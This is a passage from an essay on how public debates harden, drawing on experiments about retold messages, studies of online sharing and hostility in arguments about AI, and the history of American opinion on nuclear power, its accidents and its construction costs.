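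As well as becoming more negative, messages in the triclosan chains shifted towards the views of the people passing them on. People who thought the chemical dangerous tended to drop the reassuring statements, while people who thought it safe tended to drop the alarming ones. The correlation was modest, at 0.25, but Moussaïd and colleagues used the idea in a simulation that is more relevant to moderate messages than the experiments are.

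In the simulation, a listener's opinion moves part of the way towards the message:

*new concern* = *old concern* + *s* × (*negative share of the message* − *old concern*)

Concern runs from 0 to 1, and *s*, the influence of the message, was about 0.45 in the experiment. Someone with a concern of 0.3 who hears a message that is 80% negative moves to 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.5, or about 0.53. That person then passes on a slightly altered message, which tends to be closer to their own opinion.

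When Moussaïd and colleagues put a neutral message into a group of worried people, it soon became alarming. Among people who were not worried, messages became reassuring, including some that started out negative. In a neutral group, a neutral message could become alarming or reassuring, because small random changes built up. After 50 retellings, most messages were strongly one-sided.

So balance was unstable in the simulation, as the case against moderation requires, but alarm had no built-in advantage. The effect was strongest when everyone in the group began with the same opinion. When Moussaïd and colleagues gave the simulated people as wide a range of opinions as the real participants had, the message still became more one-sided, but people's opinions remained varied. Public conversation can therefore become one-sided without public opinion doing the same. This process differs from the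 availability cascades described by Kuran and Sunstein, in which doubters fall silent for fear of blame, because the simulated people repeat what seems right to them.

Reassurance can spread faster than alarm even when the danger is real. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments*, participants could send their neighbours "safe" or "danger" signals while a simulated disaster might or might not be coming. Safe signals spread significantly faster than danger signals, whether or not they were true. In a follow-up, *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, false safe signals travelled further than true warnings in the first round of a disaster, but the warnings travelled further in later rounds. People who had been through a disaster had apparently learned to pass warnings on. These results fit Bensinger's fear of underreaction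 at least as well as Bostrom's fear of a stampede.

### What people click on and share

Laboratory chains are small, and their participants don't compete for attention as online publishers constantly do. Between 2013 and 2015, the website Upworthy showed different headlines for the same story to randomly chosen visitors, which left an unusually good record of what worked. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these trials, covering more than 53,000 headlines.

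Each negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by about 1%. These effects are small, but a publisher with millions of readers would still have reason to care about them. At the average click rate of 1.39%, 100,000 views would bring about 1,390 clicks, and an extra negative word would add roughly 30.

The same trials contradict the rest of the popular theory, that short and frightening headlines attract more readers. Longer headlines got more clicks, and length had a larger effect than negativity. Words associated with sadness increased clicks, but moral words and words associated with fear reduced them. The result for anger was inconclusive. None of these measures shows whether the story took an extreme position.

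Robertson and colleagues suggested that fear and anger may matter more when people share a story than when they read it, since sharing is public and shows others which side they are on. Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) had found in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* that political messages spread further when they contained words that were both moral and emotional. Each such word was associated with about 20% more shares.

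Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, doubted that counting words in large collections of posts could show that moral language makes posts spread. They used the same method to test an absurd theory, "XYZ contagion", that messages spread because they contain the letters X, Y and Z. The letters predicted more sharing in four of their six collections.

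In *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, Brady, Rathje and colleagues repeated the original study on 849,266 posts, using an analysis plan published in advance, and again found that messages with moral-emotional words spread further. When they combined the available studies, each such word was associated with about 13% more sharing. The original study therefore probably overstated the link but did not find it by chance. However, the replication shared two authors with the original and could not show that the words themselves caused the sharing. People may use heated language about events that would have spread anyway.

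The advantage of negative messages depends on the subject and the audience, and in some settings positive language spreads further. *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* looked at tweets that mentioned research articles on Covid-19. Each positive emotional word went with a 7.5% higher rate of retweets, while negative words made no detectable difference. People sharing research may want to pass on good news, or they may differ from people who argue about politics.

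### Who does the shouting about AI?

Debates about AI have been studied less. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that there are still relatively few large-scale studies of how people talk about the subject.

The largest recent study concerns hostility. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, written between November 2022 and June 2026. Twenty-one communities existed to support, oppose or argue about AI, and four were for general discussion of it. After removing deleted and nearly empty posts, the researchers had a language model label the remaining 336,000 or so. A post counted as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave the discussion.

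In communities devoted to the dispute over AI, 30.0% of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4% in general communities. The rate was 35.6% in the pro-AI communities and 29.1% in the anti-AI ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the pro-AI communities, two-thirds of toxic posts attacked people who opposed AI. Toxic posts in the largest anti-AI communities likewise targeted people who supported AI, while those in some smaller ones mostly insulted the AI itself.

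Hostility was also concentrated in the communities devoted to the dispute, which supplied 19% of the labelled posts but 62% of the toxic ones. Those communities therefore give a poor idea of how people discuss AI elsewhere on the same site. The toxic share rose from 24.3% in 2023 to 30.3% in 2024, then stayed roughly level. When a new image generator caused a row in March 2025, the number of posts more than doubled but the toxic share hardly changed.

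This is good evidence of affective polarisation among people who join communities for arguing about AI. It is weak evidence of how extreme their opinions are, because a person can politely demand a permanent ban or rudely defend a sensible safety test. Zhang and colleagues also did not measure whether hostile posts reached more readers.

*Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, Luo and colleagues, 2023) found that people overestimate how outraged others are when they post about politics. This led them to think that whole groups were more hostile and more extreme. The error was larger among people who spent more time learning about politics from social media. If moderates make the same mistake about AI, they will underestimate how many people share their views, and so may speak up less often.

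Optimists can also get plenty of attention. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (Bose, 2026) compared posts about AI and work from ten mostly optimistic accounts, including those of the heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, with posts from ten accounts that focused more on job losses. In a sample of 96 posts, the optimists' posts got 3.1 times as much engagement on average, or 2.7 times after adjusting for their larger followings.

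That adjustment was very weak. The optimists had about nine times as many followers, but Bose divided engagement by the logarithm of the follower count, which differed by only about 17% between the groups. Dividing by the follower count itself would reverse the result, giving the worried accounts roughly three times as much engagement per follower. Bose also found no difference when choosing posts by keyword instead of by author, and the result did not replicate on Reddit. The study mostly shows that famous executives have large audiences, which matters in a public debate but has little to do with the appeal of their message.

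### Does the most alarming message win?

News coverage of AI became more alarming after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports on 400 randomly chosen news sentences that mentioned both AI and danger, half from before the launch and half from after. Two people judged whether each sentence presented AI as the source of the danger. One put the share at 35% before and 64% after, and the other at 31% and 67.5%. But the increase came largely from specific dangers such as fraud, along with a vaguer general worry, and a news story that warns about fake voices on the telephone is negative without being extreme.

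Less dramatic warnings may be more effective than the warning that AI could kill everyone. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that messages about extinction had failed to produce lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the danger with their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found more promise in those about harms closer to everyday life, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. This result counts against the view that the more frightening message always wins, but it needs an independent check because the researchers have links to advocacy and were looking for messages that would mobilise people.

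A dramatic message does not necessarily drive out a measured one. Ball and others complain that talk of the apocalypse distracts from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read dramatic warnings remained highly concerned about present problems. However, the experiments measured concern soon after reading and could not show which worry would get a politician's attention a year later.

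### Can hopeful extremes spread too?

If fear were the only thing that made an idea spread, extreme optimism about AI should have died out. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, tries to explain why it has not. Successionism is the view that AI will replace humanity and that this would be good, heroic or at least inevitable. The essay offers an argument about how such a view could spread, with quotations as illustrations but no measurements. It runs roughly as follows:

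1. People who build AI mostly know the arguments that it could be disastrous, yet want to think of themselves as good. Others are sad at the prospect of becoming obsolete, or used to thinking that progress makes life better.
2. These conflicts are unpleasant, so a story that removes them has an advantage whether or not it is true.
3. The ideal story would make AI developers heroes, put them on the right side of history and promise a good future.
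4. The materials for one already exist. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children", for example, and others describe the replacement of humans as a law of nature.

Readers objected in the comments that much the same story could be told about people who fear AI. One wondered whether being nearly certain of doom was the comfortable belief, since further bad news hardly hurts someone who holds it, and their own failure to help does not decide the fate of the world. Another pointed out that explaining people's beliefs by the comfort they bring, without first answering their reasons, could discredit almost any belief. The essay's author replied that comfort was only one of many reasons ideas spread, and agreed that the fear of AI was also an interesting case.

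The objection weakens the essay as an attack on successionism but makes it more relevant to moderation. If certainty brings relief, people can find that relief at either extreme of the debate. Moderates have to accept that disaster is possible but not assured, and that their own choices may matter, which is tiring to believe even when it is put in a short slogan.

The comments also give a small example of how qualifications disappear. The essay had argued that a future humanity might reasonably choose to hand over to AI, but that people are still very far from the limits of their own potential. One reader condensed the essay's arguments into soundbites of about five words, and this one became "AI Now is too soon". The reader then felt bad about having made ammunition, and another reader warned that catchy phrases can polarise a debate.

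Whether comfort drives beliefs about AI is still an open question, but a survey could check one of the essay's claims, that the pressure should be strongest among people closest to the development of advanced AI. If so, both successionism and near-certainty of doom should be more common inside AI companies than in similar technical jobs elsewhere, and uncertainty should be rarer.

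## How did the American argument over nuclear power harden?

The experiments on retelling lasted hours or days, but Americans have argued about nuclear power for more than seventy years. Pollsters have surveyed them about it for most of that time, and the polling records make it possible to check who moved to a fixed position and when.

### The promise came first

The first simple message to spread was hopeful. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), predicted that nuclear electricity would be "too cheap to meter". The AEC was the federal agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Officials often told the public that nuclear power would pay, although the government's own studies from the 1940s and 1950s were pessimistic about this, according to the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER 1999), a critic of the industry.

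The public was more measured than Strauss. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* describes a 1957 survey in which 20% of Americans were almost sure that nuclear power would bring great benefits, and 14% doubted that people would use it wisely or were certain they would not. Most, 56%, thought it could help if people learned to use it wisely. When another pollster asked in 1964 whether it would be a benefit or a curse, 45% said a benefit, 28% a curse, and only 14% both or neither. The questions are too different to show that opinion had changed, but the results suggest that more people take a middle position when pollsters offer it as an answer.

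The builders did little to find out how to use nuclear power wisely. The Atomic Energy Commission had meant to explore several kinds of reactor, according to *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate*, by Taylor Dotson and Michael Bouchey in The New Atlantis. But the navy wanted a submarine reactor before the Soviet Union had one, and Captain Hyman Rickover, who ran the programme, chose a design cooled by ordinary water. The first civilian plant, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957, used the same type. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold plants at a fixed price, initially at a loss, and utilities ordered many large ones before anybody had much experience of running them.

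Dotson and Bouchey think a slower start with several designs would have exposed flaws before they became public failures, and might have kept the public's trust. That can't be tested. But the United States passed up a slower pace because of military and commercial hurry, well before it had a large anti-nuclear movement.

### Critics who started with conditions

Some of the best-known critics of nuclear power did not call for a ban at first. In the 1960s the Sierra Club, a conservation group, argued about where to put nuclear plants rather than whether to build them. In 1966 its board accepted a site at Diablo Canyon, on the California coast, to save the Nipomo Dunes. David Brower, its executive director, opposed the deal but lost. He left in 1969, after this and other disputes, and founded a rival group, Friends of the Earth.

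In January 1974 the club's board came out against new reactors until the country had solved the problems of reactor safety, waste and the diversion of material into weapons. The country would also need regulators who could enforce the solutions, and policies to curb excessive energy use and needless economic growth. This was formally a pause, but better engineering alone could not end it, because no reactor could satisfy the condition about growth. In later statements the club dropped the conditions and called itself "unequivocally opposed" to nuclear energy.

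The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded by staff and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1969, made a narrower demand. In 1971 its physicists questioned whether the emergency cooling systems in new reactors would work, and asked the government to stop licensing plants until it had settled the matter. The AEC held long hearings and tightened its rules. The group's director from 1972 to 1979 recalls in San Onofre Syndrome's *How Safe Are Nuclear Power Plants?* that Thomas Wellock, a historian of nuclear regulation, later called it "nuclear power's most effective critic". The group kept criticising the industry, but in 2018 it supported temporary financial help for unprofitable plants with good safety records, because it expected that gas would otherwise replace many of them.

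One group's conditional position became absolute, but the scientists' did not. This may be because the scientists had asked a question that tests could answer, so they could say when they were satisfied.

In a 1976 essay, Amory Lovins, a physicist who worked with Friends of the Earth, presented energy policy as a choice between a "hard path" of large coal and nuclear stations and a "soft path" of small, renewable sources. Atomic Insights' *Saving the environment from Environmentalism Part II*, by a critic of the environmental movement, calls this a rigid choice. That choice left little room for people who wanted both wind turbines and a few well-run reactors.

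The anti-nuclear movement treated Juanita Ellis as a champion until she compromised with a power company, and then made her an outcast. Ellis, a church secretary in Texas, helped found a citizens' group in the 1970s after reading about nuclear accident insurance in a gardening magazine. By 1982 the group was the only one still representing the public at the licensing hearings for the Comanche Peak plant. With help from whistleblowers, it submitted a 445-page brief on defective pipe supports, and inspectors eventually found more than 5,000 of them. A new manager at the company then offered Ellis a deal, which she accepted. She would stop opposing the licence, and the company would pay her group's costs, admit its mistakes in public, and give the group access to the plant and a seat on its safety board.

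Dotson and Bouchey present her story as evidence that cooperation works, and the plant has had a clean safety record since it opened in 1990. Her story is also a clear case of a movement punishing someone for getting most of what a moderate would want. But one case can't show how often this happened, and a company facing a less determined opponent might never have offered the terms she got.

### Opinion before and after the accidents

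On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reviewed more than forty polls from the months that followed. In Harris polls, supporters of new plants led opponents by 26 percentage points before the accident and by one point just after it. The lead recovered to 19 points by August, but disappeared twice in the autumn, around the time a presidential commission published its report. In January 1980 the lead was 12 points.

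Most Americans took up neither slogan and would have accepted a pause followed by building under stricter rules. Only 15% to 20% wanted to shut every plant permanently and build no more. Between 67% and 75% approved of a temporary halt to new plants until the safety questions were answered, and only 21% to 26% objected to more licences if the government insisted on better safety standards. California had enacted a temporary halt to new plants in 1976, tied to progress on waste disposal.

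Resources for the Future saw signs of polarisation. In 1978, 44% of people said they were neutral about the anti-nuclear movement, and a year later that share had fallen by nine points. But sympathisers gained only four points and opponents half a point, so about half of the people who stopped being neutral joined neither camp.

Over a longer period opinion moved much further. ABC News/Washington Post's *Opposition to Nuclear Power Spikes* (2011) collected answers to a question about building more plants:

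| Date | Favour | Oppose | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1976 | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| 9 April 1979, after Three Mile Island | 47% | 45% | 8% |
| November 1980 | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| April 1983 | 27% | 65% | 8% |
| 30 April 1986, days after Chernobyl | 28% | 68% | 4% |
| 19 May 1986 | 19% | 78% | 3% |
| March 1990 | 22% | 76% | 2% |
| July 2008 | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| April 2011, after Fukushima | 33% | 64% | 3% |

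American support for nuclear power fell by 42 percentage points between 1976 and May 1986, 34 of them by 1983, three years before the Chernobyl explosion. The biggest drop, from 47% to 27%, came between 1980 and 1983, when there was no famous accident. The figures up to 1980 come from Harris and the later ones from other pollsters, so part of that drop may reflect a change in polling method.

In a second series of polls, most of the fall in approval also came before Chernobyl. *Poll*, by Dutton, De Pinto and colleagues, gives CBS News figures of 69% approval for new plants in 1977 and 34% in 1986. Approval was 46% after Three Mile Island, according to a New York Times report that Ganzer (2011) reposted, so 23 of the 35 points had already been lost by 1979.

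Support for a plant nearby began to fall even earlier. In 1971, 58% of Americans were willing to have one in their community, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994), and in 1980 only 28% were. Harris found a majority against a local plant in October 1978, five months before the accident at Three Mile Island. CBS and The New York Times repeated the question just after the accident, and the answers had hardly changed. The accident therefore sped up a loss of confidence that had already begun.

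### Which frames gained ground

The sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani offered an explanation for the early decline in *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989). They looked at how television news, news magazines, editorial cartoons and syndicated columns had presented the subject since 1945. They sorted the material into "packages", each built around a frame, which is a central idea that tells people what an issue is about. The main ones were:

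- *Progress*: nuclear power is part of economic and technological development, and its opponents are afraid of change.
- *Energy independence*: it frees the country from foreign oil.
- *Soft paths*: it belongs to a wasteful way of life that people should give up.
- *Public accountability*: companies profit from it and nobody can hold them responsible.
- *Not cost effective*: it costs more than it is worth.
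- *Runaway*: people have released something they can't control.
- *Devil's bargain*: the benefits are real, but a terrible price will fall due sooner or later.

For about two decades after the Second World War, nuclear power was framed almost entirely as progress, but other frames emerged in the 1970s. Big Think's *Going Nuclear* describes how public accountability and runaway technology became the main frames once Three Mile Island was in the news. *Time* magazine put the reactor on its cover under the words "Nuclear Nightmare", and reporters looked for faults at other plants. Chernobyl later strengthened both frames.

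The ambivalent frame, Devil's Bargain, did not become dominant, though it was available to both sides. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory and supported nuclear power, wrote in 1972 that nuclear engineers had made a "Faustian bargain" with society. In *From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island*, Olds adapted Gamson and Modigliani's method to study the opponents' rhetoric alone. Olds found that opponents adopted Devil's Bargain after the Pandora's Box and Mirage frames, then replaced it with a second Mirage.

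Yet public opinion stayed fairly moderate. In November 1986, seven months after Chernobyl, pollsters asked people to consider all the energy sources available for large-scale use. According to HuffPost, 52% called nuclear power a "not good, but realistic" choice, while 23% called it good and 23% bad. Even among people who opposed new plants in spring 1986, 47% wanted the existing ones to keep running and 45% wanted them shut.

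Moderate views of nuclear power became less prominent in the news, but half the country still held one when a pollster described it. This is the best evidence in the nuclear case for separating the public debate from public opinion. Gamson and Modigliani thought news coverage was an essential background to opinion and helped explain both the decline in support before 1979 and the rebound when the headlines faded. But they treated coverage and opinion as parallel systems. Growing public suspicion may have changed the coverage, just as coverage may have changed opinion.

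### Questions that science cannot settle

Weinberg also described a kind of question that made the dispute hard to end. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), he used the term "trans-scientific" for questions that can be put to science but that science cannot answer. His main example was the harm from very low doses of radiation. He estimated that researchers would need about eight billion mice to test directly whether a dose of 150 millirem raises the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent. The number of animals needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting an effect half as large would take about four times as many.

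The same difficulty affects estimates of deaths from Chernobyl. Suppose, for illustration, that fallout gave each of 500 million people an extra one-in-20,000 chance of dying of cancer, causing 25,000 deaths. If a fifth of those people would die of cancer anyway, the total would rise from 100 million to 100,025,000, an increase too small for statisticians to detect in the records. Whether to count the extra deaths depends on what one assumes about the effects of tiny doses and whether one would rather risk overcounting or undercounting.

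Dotson and Bouchey built their argument on Weinberg's idea. They compared four estimates of Chernobyl's death toll, the highest almost 5,000 times the lowest. Michael Shellenberger, a campaigner for nuclear power, put it at no more than 200 by counting only deaths that researchers could attribute directly to the accident. A group of United Nations and other agencies estimated 4,000 for the most contaminated areas. Lisbeth Gronlund of the Union of Concerned Scientists calculated at least 27,000 by including people far away, and a 2007 Russian publication gave a figure of 985,000.

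In their view, appeals to "the facts" then froze the dispute in roughly this way:

1. The evidence permits several readings, and values help decide between them.
2. Each side picks the reading it likes and calls it the science.
3. Anyone who disagrees must therefore be ignorant, emotional or corrupt.
4. Nobody bargains with such people, so nothing changes.

Shellenberger called nuclear sceptics "enemies of the earth". On the other side, Senator Bernie Sanders said that "scientists tell us" the country can become carbon neutral without nuclear power. Dotson and Bouchey instead propose small-scale trials of new reactors, with groups of citizens helping to direct them.

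The argument explains why more research did not bring agreement, but it makes the estimates look more equally sound than they are. The Russian figure was based on the assumption that the accident had caused every death so far among the clean-up crews, some 125,000, which is a poor inference whatever one's values. It is also hard to tell whether claims that only one side had the facts caused the deadlock, because opponents who already distrust each other will make such claims too.

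### Was the public simply mistaken?

Many supporters of nuclear power say the public was afraid of the wrong thing. Steven Pinker, who now doubts the dangers of AI, blamed "unfounded fears", and a writer in The New Republic blamed the Democrats' "irrational fear". Cohen and Lichter, in *Nuclear Power*, reported that most scientific experts still strongly supported the technology while public opposition grew. They thought that activists and the mass media had taken decisions away from professionals. A later 13-year study by Lichter's research centre, described in the Los Angeles Times, found that coverage at seven large news organisations was mostly negative. Lichter is connected to both findings, so they are not independent, and because the industry had real construction faults, negative coverage was not necessarily unfair.

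Some fears were mistaken. In a New York Times poll after Three Mile Island, 36% of people believed that the accident would cause a mushroom-cloud explosion, which a power reactor cannot produce. But mistaken beliefs about safety do not explain all of the opposition. In the Harris series, 64% of people called plants at least somewhat safe in October 1978 and 67% did just after the accident, although support for building more had dropped sharply.

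The same gap appeared after the Fukushima accident in Japan. In an April 2011 ABC News/Washington Post poll, 53% of Americans said nuclear plants were safe, but 64% opposed building new ones. Among people who thought the plants "very safe", 84% wanted more, compared with 33% of those who thought them "somewhat safe". Someone who expects a reactor to run well but can't rule out a catastrophe may reasonably prefer another source of power, particularly if they would bear the risk without having a say in it.

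Distrust explains part of this better than ignorance does. The company that ran Three Mile Island first played the accident down and then had to correct itself, and majorities consistently accused it of hiding the danger. Lovering and Hobbs Baker, who want to see new reactors, told the industry in *Can Nuclear Go Local* (2021) to stop expecting public support and to earn it by answering its opponents' real concerns. After decades of research into people's attitudes, the National Academies' *The Social Acceptance Challenge* (2023) still ranked public opposition among the most prominent obstacles to new plants.

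### The turn back

By 2023, however, opinion was already shifting in favour of nuclear power. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S* tracks support for using nuclear energy, which is easier to agree to than building more plants. Support was 57% in 1994 and peaked at 62% in 2010. It fell to 44% in 2016, the only time Gallup has found a majority opposed, and was 61% in March 2025. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) reports that support for building more plants rose from 43% to 59% in five years.

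Both parties have changed their views on nuclear power, but not clearly together. The 2016 party figures below come from Common Dreams (2016), and the figures on government encouragement come from Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026).

| Question | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours using nuclear energy, 2016 to 2025 | 53% to 74% | 34% to 46% | 19 to 28 |
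| Favours more plants, 2020 to 2025 | 53% to 69% | 37% to 52% | 16 to 17 |
| Government should encourage it, 2022 to 2026 | 42% to 54% | 32% to 38% | 10 to 16 |

Nuclear power still divides the parties less than other energy sources do. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports that 52% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats wanted more emphasis on nuclear power in March 2026. The ten-point gap compares with 59 points for wind. Gallup (2026) also found that 53% of Americans would oppose a plant in their own area, down from 63% in 2001.

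Politicians of both parties have acted on the change. Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 with only two senators voting against it. The law cut licensing fees for developers of advanced reactors and required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the AEC's successor as regulator, to avoid limiting nuclear power unnecessarily. In May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders that set a goal of quadrupling the country's nuclear capacity by 2050 and an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors. Construction has barely begun, and in 2025 the country had 94 working reactors, down from 111 in 1990.

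The strength of people's views has also changed. After Fukushima, 67% of Americans were strongly for or against new plants, up from 48% in 2008. In May 2026, the *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026) found 77% in favour of nuclear energy, but only 30% strongly in favour and 5% strongly opposed. The other 65% leaned one way or the other. Bisconti writes to help the industry win support and gave people no neutral option, but in Gallup's 2025 figures a small majority, 52%, also held milder views for or against. Only 58% of Bisconti's respondents thought most of their community was in favour, so supporters may still underestimate how many people agree with them.

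### What moved opinion?

Accidents explain several of the falls but not the one in 2016, when Republican support dropped from 68% to 53% in a year with no new disaster. Gallup suggested that cheap petrol had made people less interested in new sources of energy. High prices seem to have the opposite effect. The earlier peak in support, around 2008, coincided with soaring petrol prices and growing worry about global warming. In Bisconti's survey, 44% of people who thought energy was a very serious problem strongly favoured nuclear power, compared with 20% of everyone else.

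Worry about energy cannot fully explain the growing support for nuclear power, because the share of Americans who worried a great deal about energy's cost and availability fell from 47% in 2022 to 35% in 2025 while support kept rising. Climate change probably contributed, since 40% of the supporters whom Pew Research Center questioned gave clean or low-carbon power as their main reason. Technology companies now want reactors for their AI data centres, and some hope to revive closed plants, including one at Three Mile Island. The ADVANCE Act cannot explain the increase Pew found in the share of Democrats who want the government to encourage nuclear power, because that increase happened between 2022 and 2023, before the Act. The executive orders cannot have caused the rise in support either, because they came after the 2025 surveys.

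Facts may have helped more than Dotson and Bouchey expected when they wrote that people now ignore statistics in favour of nuclear power. In 2025 Bisconti showed people a graph of how much of the time different kinds of power station run at full output. Strong support for nuclear power rose from 29% to 44%, and opposition fell from 28% to 15%. There was no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted. A year later, eight well-liked messages about benefits and safety raised strong support by only three points. Engineers can settle by measurement how much of the time a power station runs at full output, but they can't settle questions about low-dose radiation that way.

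## Did opposition stop nuclear power, or did cost?

In 1976, 61% of Americans favoured building more nuclear plants. By then, electricity companies had already placed their last order of the twentieth century that led to a working American reactor. The wider public turned against nuclear power too late to explain why successful orders stopped. A determined minority might still have stopped them by winning rules and delays that made reactors too expensive, so opposition and cost are not entirely separate explanations.

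### Orders stopped long before openings did

*Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011) tracks American reactors from construction permit to completion, cancellation or closure. Utilities cancelled more than half of the reactors they ordered, including every one ordered after 1973. They placed their last order in 1978, the year before the accident. *Three Mile Island* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013) notes that 40% of American cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

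New plants kept opening in the 1980s because utilities had ordered them years earlier. If, for example, utilities ordered ten reactors a year through 1973 and none afterwards, and each took twelve years to open, ten would open every year through 1985 and none from 1986. Someone counting openings would conclude that the industry was healthy until 1986, the year of the Chernobyl accident, although orders had stopped twelve years earlier.

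The delay between ordering a reactor and completing it explains much of the disagreement about when nuclear construction stopped. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, counted operating reactors in 34 countries and found that growth slowed sharply just after Chernobyl, above all in democracies. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) took their graph to show that the disaster ended nuclear construction in the United States. But American utilities had ordered no reactors in the eight years before Chernobyl, and by then they were finishing the last of their old orders.

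The case that the Three Mile Island accident held back nuclear power is stronger. In *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, Poberejsky and Gex (2024) accept that the industry was already in trouble, but note that utilities abandoned 32 reactors during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident. Abandoning a half-built plant wastes far more money than dropping a plan. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* also blames the accident for delays and soaring costs at plants then under construction, about a third of the American fleet. But interest rates reached about 20% in those years and utilities had too many power stations, so the timing also fits an economic explanation.

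Poberejsky and Gex then estimated, from the experience of other countries, that the United States could have had 200 more reactors without the accident. They calculated that nuclear power could have supplied about 94% of the country's electricity, partly because they expected reactors to become about three times as powerful. Since reactor orders had collapsed before 1979, their estimate of the accident's effect also includes the effects of other differences between the United States and those countries.

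Chernobyl probably did slow nuclear construction outside the United States. Csereklyei (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, studied reactors under construction in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. Three Mile Island had no worldwide effect on construction starts, but Chernobyl reduced them, and in some regions the effect wore off after ten to thirty years. Construction starts are better evidence than a count of working reactors because they come sooner after the decision to build.

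| Source | What it counts | Turning point |
|---|---|---|
| Koomey and Hultman | American orders, cancellations and completions | Mid-1970s |
| Poberejsky and Gex | American reactors, compared with other countries | 1979 |
| Csereklyei | Reactors under construction in 31 countries | 1986 |
| Makarin and colleagues | Operating reactors in 34 countries | 1986 |

### Why each new plant cost more

Forecasters usually expect reactors to get cheaper as builders gain experience. The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls each time the total capacity built doubles, and forecasters tend to assume a rate between 1% and 10% for nuclear power. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, looked at 107 American plants and found a rate of minus 115%. At that rate, a cost of $1,000 per kilowatt rises to $2,150 when capacity doubles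 and to about $4,600 when it doubles again.

Eash-Gates and colleagues examined separately the four standard designs that utilities built most, because an average could hide progress on particular designs. Costs rose for all four, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest. The later plants of each design were also built in more difficult years, so the increases do not necessarily mean that experience made builders worse.

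Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, examined seven countries and found that the cost of nuclear power stopped falling and began to rise in the late 1960s and 1970s. At the start of that period, the Sierra Club was still arguing about where to put reactors, and none of the famous accidents had happened.

Researchers disagree about whether nuclear power has to become more expensive. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors ever built. They found that costs rose much less in many countries than in the United States, and fell in some periods. They concluded that the technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

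Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, accused Lovering and colleagues of using data selectively, ignoring problems with the French figures, and including misleading costs from early experimental and demonstration reactors. They also objected to the use of overnight cost, which excludes interest during construction, and told serious students of the subject to look elsewhere.

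The objection about interest is important, because delay is one of the main things that makes a reactor expensive. If a utility spends money at a steady rate and borrows it all at 10%, the total bill is

*overnight cost* × (*e*^(0.1*T*) − 1) / (0.1*T*)

where *T* is the number of years of construction. Interest adds about 37% to the overnight cost of a plant that takes six years, and about 93% if it takes twelve. The delay alone raises the total bill by about 41%, but a study of overnight costs would detect no change.

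The critics also had a weak point on France. Arnulf Grubler's earlier cost estimates implied a learning rate of minus 38%. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (Benson, 2019) reports that other researchers, using better data, found these estimates too high for the later reactors. Even minus 38% is far milder than the American figure. Eash-Gates and colleagues note that there has been hardly any independent checking of the low costs that China, Japan and South Korea report.

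The comparison with France nevertheless suggests that something about the United States made reactors especially expensive. Regulation is the most common explanation, and it would connect cost to opposition if opponents helped bring about stricter rules.

### How much of the increase came from rules?

Suppose a regulator demands stronger pipe supports when a plant is half finished. The cost spreads in steps:

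1. Engineers redraw the supports and check every system they touch.
2. The supplier stops work on the old parts and waits for new drawings.
3. Crews on the site tear out finished work, or stand idle until the parts arrive.
4. The owner pays all of them for longer, and pays more interest on the money already spent.

*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same chain, but starting with an engineer's mistake in a drawing. A new rule and a company's own mistake can therefore look almost identical in the accounts, which is why nobody has cleanly separated the two.

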